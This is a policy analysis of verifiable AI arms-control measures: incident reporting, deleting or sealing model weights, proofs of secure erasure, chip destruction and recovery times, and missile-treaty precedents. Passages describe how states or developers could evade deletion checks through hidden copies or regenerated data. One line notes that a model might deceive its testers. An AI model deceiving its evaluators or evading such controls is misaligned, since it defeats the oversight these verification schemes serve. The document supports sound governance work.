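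A government may also prefer to stay silent. Suppose that reporting an accident would do it 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while retaliation by the other side would do 50. If a report would cut the chance of retaliation from 30% to 5%, the expected harm is 15 from silence and 12.5 from reporting, so the government reports. If the other side would probably never trace the accident, and silence carries only a 10% risk of retaliation, the expected harm from silence falls to 5. Reporting would do at least 10, so the government says nothing. The channel is therefore likely to be used mostly to report accidents that the other side would discover anyway.

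Others see small steps as groundwork. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who thinks regular contact between officials could do more than a friendship between two presidents to make stability last. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that starting with something relatively easy can build mutual trust. He was speaking of farm trade, but his argument resembles Schelling's case for practice bargains. For AI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

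The record only modestly supports this view. China suspended military talks over Taiwan after years of holding them. Trust built in one area also may not carry over to another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the trade and investment boards set up in May as "a management device" that does not cover AI, advanced chips or export controls. The incident channel seems worth having because it requires little of either government and might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but its existence is weak evidence that either would keep a promise that required more.

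A step that is easy to undo is stronger evidence of sincerity when an insincere government would be less likely to take it. Suppose a government has an embarrassing accident that its rival could not have discovered. If a sincere government would report it 60% of the time and an insincere one only 10% of the time, a rival that had put the chance of sincerity at 50% would raise it to about 86% after a single report. Keeping the channel open through the next dispute over Taiwan might have a similar effect.

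Precise terms also make it easier to recognise a broken promise. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. It wanted the November talks to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. With a 24-hour deadline, for instance, a side that had not reported an intrusion after a month would clearly have broken its promise, whereas without a deadline it could say that it was still investigating.

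Abiri writes in Caixin that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before release. Sharing test results would be a natural first step, and draft AI agreements also tend to start with transparency. If an American developer shared its results for a model that Chinese researchers could use, those researchers could repeat the tests, and a false result would damage the developer's credibility. This check would not work for models that the developer kept to itself.

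## Deleting model weights

A developer that shares its test results still has the model it tested. If the results are alarming, an agreement could require the developer to delete the model's weights. Deletion resembles dismantling a warhead, except that a developer can copy weights in minutes and can later train a similar model at a price that keeps falling.

### What a deletion order must reach

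*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that the weights of the largest leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. Ordinary training already produces many copies of the weights, because developers run many instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) throughout the run. Developers make more copies when they back up the model, serve it to customers or train special versions, so erasing one copy does not prove that the others are gone.

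Deleting a file of model weights usually only marks its storage space as free, and the data stay there until something overwrites them. A developer could instead encrypt the weights and destroy the key. That is quick, but an inspector could not tell whether anyone had copied the key first. Overwriting the storage is slower but easier to check.

### What an inspector can check

The inspector first needs to know that the file is the right one. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out one possible rule, under which developers would register a hash of every checkpoint with an independent body. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different one. The hash would not reveal the weights, but it would let an inspector confirm later that the developer was erasing the registered model and not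 a decoy.

Cankaya also proposes tapping a data centre's cables to record hashes of the traffic. Inspectors could then choose past records at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. This would give inspectors a log of what the machines ran and sent, but only for traffic over the tapped cables.

An inspector can check the overwriting with a proof of secure erasure. The machine fills all its storage with new data that the inspector can predict, and the inspector then requests pieces of it from random locations. A machine that has kept old data has no room for all the new data, so it will fail some of the requests. Suppose a developer hides a one-terabyte model on 15 terabytes of disk. Each request has a one in 15 chance of landing on the missing part, so after 100 requests the developer's chance of escaping detection is about 0.1%.

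*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven versions of the technique on three small internet-connected devices and found them feasible, though they could take several seconds on slow devices.

*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for Amodo Design, describes a trial on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, followed by tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The Raspberry Pi erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive, but AI servers hold vastly more data.

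Sending enough random data to fill a rack of AI servers would take two to three hours, so in this design the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. A cheat could then throw some of the data away and regenerate it when asked. To prevent this, the design makes each value depend on earlier ones and sets a one-millisecond deadline for answers. The server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but regenerating a missing value would take at least 65,536.

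This protection makes filling the memory slow. Filling 130 gibibytes would take about 61 hours, because the machine would have to compute about 2,000 times as many values as it stored. Dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel is much faster. samdorey estimates from the H200 results that filling all the memory in one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding the disks, would take 43 minutes.

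Disks take the longest to wipe. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would need more than a day, unless it can fill its drives in parallel. The machine must also wipe everything at once, or someone could cheat by moving the weights from one disk to another during the wipe.

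A small part of each machine's memory can't be wiped, because the wiping software needs somewhere to run. The post's target for this part is less than one gibibyte. That is too small to hold a leading model, but 1,000 machines could in principle store one in pieces, so inspectors would need to check the unwiped parts separately. Neither study tested the method on a whole data centre. An earlier version of the post also omitted part of the security requirement, which suggests that the technique needs extensive adversarial testing before states rely on it.

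### The copy that nobody declared

Even if a state completely wiped every machine it declared, it could still have a copy of the weights on a hidden drive. Inspectors can prove that a state cheated by finding one copy, but they can't prove that it deleted every copy, no matter how many inspections find nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements.

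Verifying that a state has deleted every copy of a model's weights is harder than verifying that it has declared all its plutonium. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor produced and look for a shortfall in the declared stock, but copying a file leaves no shortfall. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and thinks a state might be unable to convince others even if it had erased every copy.

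Most proposed checks target activities larger than storing a file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. It divides verification into checking the uses that a state declares and looking for undeclared ones. A stored copy of a model uses no AI chips, so checks on chip use would miss it until someone ran it.

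People may provide better evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Suppose each person who knows the secret independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. A hidden data centre known to 50 people would then have a 92% chance of exposure, while a hidden drive known to three would have a 14% chance.

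The damage a hidden copy can do depends on the chips available to run it. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A state with a secret copy and a small cluster could ask it for help with a weapon design. Running it millions of times over would still take large data centres, which inspectors have a better chance of finding. Barnett therefore says that the creation of a dangerous model should at least trigger monitoring of what its developer runs, although someone may already have smuggled the weights out.

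A claim to have deleted weights would be more believable if monitoring had started before training. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside one data centre and watching that site closely. They also discuss limiting the site's external bandwidth so that it is enough for text but too low for joint training with other sites. This limit would also slow a leak. At one megabyte per second, for instance, a terabyte would take almost 12 days to copy out.

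Guards would still have to watch for people carrying drives and for side channels (unintended signals such as radio emissions). Barnett points out that the developer is also harder to guard against than an outside thief, because it has much better access to its own hardware. For existing models, no record of such monitoring covers their whole history, and inspectors cannot create one afterwards.

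### What it costs to train the model again

A state that really does delete every copy can still retrain the model with the data, code and researchers it has kept. If the cost of doing so falls by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years:

**cost later = cost now ÷ aᵗ**

If training costs fall by a factor of three each year, replacing a deleted model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $167 million after one year and $56 million after two.

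The $500 million is a reasonable round figure for 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates to July 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In these estimates, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life, so a state that had also destroyed its chips would have to pay far more up front.

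The value of *a* is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of about three or four. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate of 60 on a comparison of models that reached the same capability at different dates. These figures cover only the fall in computing needed, so cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

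| Yearly factor, *a* | Basis | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | $250 million | $125 million |
| 3 | Lower published estimates | $167 million | $56 million |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | $50 million | $5 million |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | $10 million | $200,000 |
| 60 | MIRI's estimate | $8 million | $140,000 |

The bottom rows may be unreliable. Epoch AI warns that the data are limited and that developers can tune models to score well on tests without making them as capable in real use. Costs fell more slowly in one long-running case. Willison (2026) reports that GPT-2, an OpenAI model that cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, could be matched for about $73 in January 2026. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, including any savings from better hardware. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and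 some improvements in training save more on large models than on small ones. A replacement cost of $5 million to $125 million after two years seems a reasonable working range.

Even the full price of a training run would not deter a leading company. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $500 million run would be about 5% of that.

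The final training run is also a small part of a developer's investment. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with around 10% going to the final runs for released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. Much of the rest went to experiments and generating data. A developer that deletes a model still knows which experiments worked and need not repeat the failures.

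Reversal time would shrink along with the cost. If a run took 100 days and the computing needed fell tenfold in a year, the same chips could produce a replacement in about 10 days, leaving a rival that had counted on 100 days' warning with very little. Limits on AI research would slow the fall in computing needed. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, for example, the replacement would still cost about $222 million after two years. The effect of deletion therefore lasts longer when the agreement also restricts chips or research.

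### What survives in other models

Much of a deleted model's ability can survive in other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and was trained with about 3% of the computing used to train BERT.

According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. Those exchanges would remain useful even if every copy of the original weights was deleted. A deletion order would therefore also have to cover stored outputs and distilled models, and the outputs may be in another country.

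The state might also be able to download a substitute. The researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that lag held, a state that deleted a leading model would give up about three months of exclusive ability. It would give up more if the agreement also stopped developers everywhere from publishing models that strong.

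### Publishing weights cannot be undone

Publishing model weights, unlike deleting them, creates copies that nobody can recall. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. This category includes models that others could modify to cause catastrophic harm, as well as those that can already cause it. If a developer shares the weights with only a few groups, the authorities may be able to prevent further spread, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

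A promise not to publish a model's weights is a reversible commitment, although a state that breaks it can't undo the publication. A state that keeps the promise can still use the model, lock it away, delete it or, if the other parties agree, publish it, while a state that deletes the weights gives up those options.

Those options are worth most while people are still learning how dangerous the model is, as with the undeveloped land in Arrow and Fisher's argument. A ban on publishing the weights should therefore come before any requirement to delete them. Putting the ban first would also stop a developer that objected to a deletion order from defeating it by releasing the weights.

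### Keeping the weights under seal

There are good reasons to keep even a dangerous model, because deleting it destroys evidence that retraining cannot restore. If the model deceived its testers, safety researchers would want to study that particular model, because a retrained one could regain the lost capability but would have different weights and might behave differently. Investigators might also need the original to settle whether a developer had lied about what it could do.

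Businesses and public services may also depend on the model and would need time to replace it. If the developer has committed to preserving its retired models, as Anthropic has, a treaty ordering deletion would have to override that commitment.

Sealed storage would meet some of these needs. The developer could encrypt the weights, store the file under guard and erase its working copies. The states would divide the key between them, so that neither could open the file alone, even after seizing it. A registered hash would let inspectors confirm that the sealed file was the right model. If both states agreed, researchers could later study the model under supervision.

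| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What undoing it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to publish | Its owner | A decision to publish | A single breach is permanent |
| Use only in a monitored data centre | Its owner, under watch | Expelling the monitors or smuggling out the weights | Leaks |
| Sealed storage | Nobody, unless both states agree | Both parts of the key, or retraining | Hidden copies; the store needs lasting protection |
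| Deletion | Nobody | Retraining | Hidden copies; loss of evidence |
| Publication | Anyone with enough chips | Nothing can undo it | Permanent access for misusers |

Neither sealing nor deleting model weights works if the owner has kept a hidden copy. Without one, an owner acting alone would have to retrain the model in either case, so deletion adds little to breakout time. Its main advantage over sealing is that deleted weights can't be stolen. That could justify deletion where a single leak would be catastrophic and researchers had already learned what they needed from the model. In most other cases sealing seems the better first step, because the states can still delete the weights later.

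Sealing lets the owner's rival effectively delete the file without the owner's consent, because the file becomes permanently unreadable if either state destroys its part of the key. The owner could reduce that risk by giving a third party a spare part of the key, but the third party could then help one state open the file without the other's consent.

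## Destroying chips and dismantling data centres and chip factories

AI models need chips to run, and chips can't be copied the way a file of weights can. Destroying chips therefore reduces a state's stock, and inspectors can watch it happen. This is why *Verification for International AI Governance* treats chips as easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. But factories keep making new chips, so the effect of destroying old ones depends on how fast replacements arrive.

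### Counting chips and watching their destruction

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. These inspections could start almost at once with present technology.

Before chips were destroyed in front of inspectors, the owner would hand over a list of serial numbers for the inspectors to compare with the manufacturer's sales records. They would run a test program on a random sample, because a serial number on the casing doesn't prove that the silicon inside works. Then they would watch the chips being shredded and weigh the scrap. If 5% of a large batch were dummies, testing 60 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

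Large working sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, drawing about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. At that rate, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need as much power as nearly 90,000 homes.

### What inspectors could miss

The inventory may be false from the start. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but an inspector given a list of only the 86,000 would have found nothing wrong.

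China's hidden stock could be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The gap between the low and high estimates is larger than the expected 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. A government could destroy everything it had declared and keep the smuggled chips in storage, where they would draw no power. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Nvidia's B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would fit in about 560 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which a warehouse could hold.

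Mismatches in trade records can show that chips have gone missing, but not where they are now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a mismatch in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Owners might also salvage parts from destroyed chips. AI processors sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data, and Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. If a machine broke the processor but left the memory intact, the owner might keep the part it most needed. Removing the stacks undamaged would be delicate and perhaps impractical in bulk, but shredding the whole package would prevent this.

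### From a seal to a demolished factory

The mildest physical step is to switch the chips off and seal the racks, with cameras and power meters to show that the chips stay off. The owner could break the seals and restart the chips within days or weeks, though inspectors would know at once.

Alternatively, the owner could move its chips to a few monitored sites, where they would keep doing permitted work. If those sites are on its own territory, it can expel the inspectors and take the chips back almost immediately. This arrangement therefore gives the other side warning but does little to delay the owner.

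Destroying the chips forces the owner to replace them. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projects that 80–160 million H100-equivalents of new data centre capacity will cost $2 trillion by 2030. This suggests a rough replacement cost of $12,500 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings and power.

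A state could also remove a data centre's power and cooling. American developers can build both quickly. Epoch AI records that SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in under six months, although this expanded an existing site. Projects in most other countries move more slowly (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and American projects face tightening limits on grid capacity and permits.

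Dismantling a data centre may add nothing to the breakout time of a state that is already waiting for new chips. It does more against a state with hidden chips, because that state would have nowhere ready to run them.

Dismantling chip factories is the most drastic of these measures. A chip factory uses lithography machines to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had an advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and projected 80,000 in 2027. At that pace, SMIC would need about two and a half years to rebuild its 2025 capacity from nothing, even if it could get the machines.

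China might not be able to replace chipmaking machines it destroyed under an agreement. American export controls already restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese-made ones until after 2030. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes its best chips with an older generation of machines. If it scrapped those and foreign suppliers refused to replace them, China could go without advanced chips for many years.

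Negotiators could target only the production lines for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, gives only about 9% of its wafer capacity to HBM in 2026, so closing those lines would spare most of the memory it makes for phones and computers. Huawei could partly work around the closure because about half of the AI chips it expects to make in 2026 use other memory, but those chips are slower at some tasks.

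The costs below come from the CSIS figures where possible. The times for seals, monitored sites and data centres are rough judgements.

| Step | Time to reverse | Cost to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off under seal | Days or weeks | Very little, apart from other states' reactions |
| Chips moved to monitored sites at home | Days | Very little, apart from other states' reactions |
| Chips destroyed | Weeks to about three years, depending on the number and the supply | Up to $12,500–25,000 per H100-equivalent |
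| Power and cooling removed | Six months to three years | Part of the same $12,500–25,000 |
| Chip factories dismantled | Two and a half years or more, and much longer without lithography machines | Probably tens of billions of dollars |

### How long replacement takes

Suppose a state destroys *D* units of computing power and receives *p* new units a year. If the supply is steady, it makes good the loss in *D/p* years. If the supply grows continuously at rate *g*, the state receives p(eᵍᵗ − 1)/g units in *t* years. Setting this equal to *D* gives:

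**recovery time = ln(1 + gD/p) ÷ g**

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.92.

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, which implies an American stock of about 14.4 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million more in 2026. If 72% of those go to American sites, *p* is about 16.6 million a year and the American stock at the end of 2026 is about 31 million.

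ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 0.46 million H100-equivalents that China bought legally, 0.45 million smuggled in and 0.90 million made domestically. Huawei's expected 2026 output would add 0.88 million, for a total of about 2.7 million.

These totals are rough and probably low. The American total leaves out Google's chips for 2026, of which its supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone. The Chinese total leaves out imports and smaller chipmakers in 2026. It also excludes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, and negotiators would have to decide which country's total should include them.

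| Each side destroys | US, steady supply | US, supply growing 2.5-fold a year | China, steady supply | China, supply growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 14 months | 9 months |
| Half its stock | 11 months | 8 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| Its whole stock | 22 months | 13 months | 37 months | 18 months |

Recovery times are better estimated by assuming that chip supply grows in the United States and stays steady in China. Huawei will probably use up its foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. If both countries destroyed half their chips, the United States would probably recover in about 8 months and China in about 18.

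Breakout could come much sooner than full recovery, because a state that wants to train one forbidden model doesn't need its whole stock back. Suppose 100,000 H100-equivalents are enough. If both countries destroyed all their chips, the United States would receive that many in about two days at the 2026 rate of supply, and China in about six weeks. If they destroyed only half, each would still have far more than 100,000, so the agreement would depend on monitoring the rest. Partial destruction would mainly limit how many experiments and copies of a model a state could run.

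If a limit on production cut new supply to a tenth of its 2026 level, the United States would need almost 19 years to replace its stock. In practice it never would, because the new chips would wear out first. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years. If chips lasted five years, the stock could not rise above 8.3 million with that reduced supply of 1.66 million a year. That is about a quarter of the present stock. If production stopped completely, the whole stock would wear out in roughly six years, even if nobody destroyed any chips.

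When production stopped, inspectors would also have to count unfinished chips. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to turn a new wafer into finished chips. At Nvidia's 2026 rate, five months of unfinished chips would become nearly 10 million H100-equivalents.

### Why equal destruction is unequal

If each side destroyed a million H100-equivalents, the United States would lose about 3% of its stock and China about 37%. The United States would replace its losses in three weeks, while China would need about 14 months. Destroying equal shares would be fairer, but the side that adds chips faster relative to its stock would still recover first.

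Negotiators could instead aim for equal recovery times. For both sides to need a year to recover at 2026 rates, the United States would have to destroy 16.6 million H100-equivalents and China 0.88 million. American politicians would probably find a 19-to-1 ratio hard to defend, even though the United States would still have about eight times as much computing power as China afterwards. The rule would also give each side a reason to understate its production, since a state that could recover faster would have to destroy more.

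The American advantage depends on other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, mostly in Taiwan, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. Limits on factories inside the United States would therefore not affect most of the supply unless Taiwan and South Korea took part. A war or blockade around Taiwan could also stop the United States from replacing its chips while SMIC's factories in China kept running.

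China's recovery would depend partly on whether the United States sold it chips. China would also pay more to replace chips at home. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has roughly half the processing power of an H100. That is about $40,000 per H100-equivalent for the chip alone, well above the CSIS range for a complete data centre. Closing factories might also hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks.

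### Old chips, private owners and permitted uses

A state would offer its oldest chips first, and these are slower and closer to failure. By ChinaTalk's figures, an Nvidia A100, first sold in 2020, counts as about a third of an H100. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for speed but not for age. Destroying a chip with one year left gives up much less than destroying an identical chip with five, so an agreement could multiply each chip's computing power by its expected remaining years.

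Because chip shipments are growing rapidly, a state gives up even less by destroying its old chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. If shipments grow 2.5-fold every year, those two years account for 84% of it. A state could therefore destroy every chip more than two years old and keep most of its computing power.

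Most of the chips also belong to companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. At the CSIS prices, replacing half the American stock would cost between about $190 billion and $390 billion. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Compensation could be lower if it covered only used chips, or higher if it included lost profits.

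If chips were destroyed, the companies that rent them would lose money as well as the companies that own them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their chips, and their contracts would fail when the chips were destroyed. If a government paid a cloud company the full value of its chips while chip production was unrestricted, the company could use the money to buy new ones. Governments could avoid this by limiting production before they paid.

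Destruction also removes computing power from uses that the agreement allows. OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, so a cut large enough to constrain those laboratories could also affect businesses that have never trained a leading model. Monitoring sites instead avoids much of this loss because inspectors can permit some work and forbid the rest.

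### Whether to destroy or seal

The best argument for destroying chips rather than sealing them is that a seal can fail all at once. A state with 31 million H100-equivalents under seal could recover much of that computing power within weeks, before its rivals had agreed on a response. A new government could order the restart without help from any factory or foreign supplier. If the state had destroyed the chips and its suppliers had stopped production, the same order would achieve little for years.

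Sealing chips would let states resume AI development safely if researchers learn how to control advanced models. Sealed chips would be available at once, while destroyed ones would cost hundreds of billions of dollars to replace. States that destroyed their chips but wanted to be able to resume would also have to keep their chip factories, which make a quick breakout possible. If they sealed the chips instead, they could close or restrict the factories and still be able to resume.

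Halting chip production and sealing existing chips therefore seems a better first step than destroying chips while the factories keep running. The sealed chips would also hold more of their value, because no newer ones would replace them. To slow a sudden restart, inspectors could store the processors in a different place from the network switches and power equipment, so that the owner would have to reassemble its data centres.

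States could still destroy some of their oldest chips early as a trial. Later, they could destroy any sealed chips beyond what they would need for permitted uses, since keeping them would increase the danger of a breakout and do little to help a safe restart.

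## Weapons destroyed on a shared timetable: missiles, plutonium and chemical arms

Rival states have already had to choose between disabling weapons and destroying them. Between 1987 and 2023 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, cut up missiles, modified bombers and destroyed almost 68,000 tonnes of chemical agents. They also agreed to dispose of surplus plutonium but mostly failed to. In each case negotiators had to decide what counted as destruction and how to treat stocks of unequal size.

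### Missiles cut in half

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles because it had more. Richter describes the principle as reciprocity of results. Both sides ended with none of these missiles, and the timetable kept them roughly balanced during the reductions. The missiles also differed in value. American missiles in West Germany could reach important Soviet targets with little warning, while the Soviet missiles threatened Europe and Asia but could not reach most of the United States.

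The main deadlines, from the treaty text held by the Reagan Library (1987), ran from the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988.

| Deadline | What each side had to do |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Let inspectors check its declared numbers; move deployed shorter-range missiles to destruction sites |
| 18 months | Destroy all shorter-range missiles (500–1,000 km) |
| 29 months | Keep no more intermediate-range missiles than would carry 200 warheads |
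| 3 years | Destroy the rest |

The 29-month limit removed most of the imbalance between the two forces. The Soviet Union began with 826 intermediate-range missiles, of which 650 were SS-20s with three warheads each, so its force counted as about 2,100 warheads against 689 for the United States. To reach the limit of 200 warheads, the Soviet Union had to give up about nine-tenths of its force and the United States about seven-tenths. The two sides then had equal limits for the final step and relatively little left to withhold. This is similar to the shrinking steps in the worked exchange.

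Another rule stopped the United States from leaving its most threatening missiles until last. At 29 months, ballistic missiles, which arrive within minutes, could not make up a larger share of a side's intermediate-range force than they had in November 1987. At that time, 247 of the 689 American missiles were Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the rest were slower cruise missiles. If the United States kept 200 missiles, at most 71 could be Pershing IIs. The rule made no difference to the Soviet Union, whose missiles in this category were all ballistic. An AI agreement might need a similar rule to stop states from scrapping only their oldest chips in the early stages.

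The treaty's elimination protocol specified how to destroy each item. Workers had to cut a launcher's chassis into two roughly equal pieces at a place other than an assembly joint, so that nobody could simply bolt the pieces back together. They burned or blew up the rocket stages of Pershing II missiles and crushed the nose sections. Inspectors from the other side watched, and both sides confirmed in writing what they had destroyed.

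However, before a missile was destroyed, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system. The United States later reused warheads from Pershing II missiles in bombs.

Inspectors could make short-notice visits for 13 years, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. They also monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. They recorded facts and ambiguities, but only governments could judge whether the other side had broken the treaty.

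These inspections ended in 2001, although the treaty had no end date. By 2008 Russia had begun testing missiles that the United States believed the treaty banned, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023). Longer inspections might not have prevented this, because the visits covered sites listed for the old missiles and Russia could develop a new one elsewhere. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of doing so, because American missile-defence sites in Europe used a type of launcher that can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

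The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Sixteen days later the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres. It could do so this quickly because it still had the Tomahawk, as the treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft.

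Putting new missiles into service took longer. In 2024 the US Army sent a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks to the Philippines, the launcher's first deployment abroad. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

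Neither country rebuilt the missile models it had cut up. Destroying them kept American missiles of this kind out of service for about three decades, and Russian ones for somewhat less. But each side could design replacements using technology the treaty had let it keep. A ban on one type of AI chip might have the same weakness if a state could still make a similar type for another purpose.

### Bombers and submarine tubes that could be changed back

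The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, covered the long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at each other's territory. Its *Conversion or Elimination Protocol*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online, sets out how to eliminate missile silos and submarine launch tubes, and how to convert or eliminate heavy bombers. Elimination ends all use of a weapon, while conversion removes its nuclear role but lets the owner keep using it for other purposes.

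START I's eliminations were as thorough as the INF Treaty's. A mobile missile stopped counting toward the treaty's limits only after workers had destroyed it and cut up its launch canister under the protocol's rules, with inspectors present. The US Air Force cut up hundreds of B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open so that Russia could see them by satellite.

New START, which entered into force in 2011, relied more on conversion. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Both sides met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The United States did so partly by converting 56 submarine launch tubes and several dozen B-52H bombers.

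The United States disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all, so each submarine now carries 20 missiles instead of 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Podvig (2018) explains in *New START controversies* that the Americans removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. On the bombers, they removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons and its connection box, and capped the wiring, according to a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

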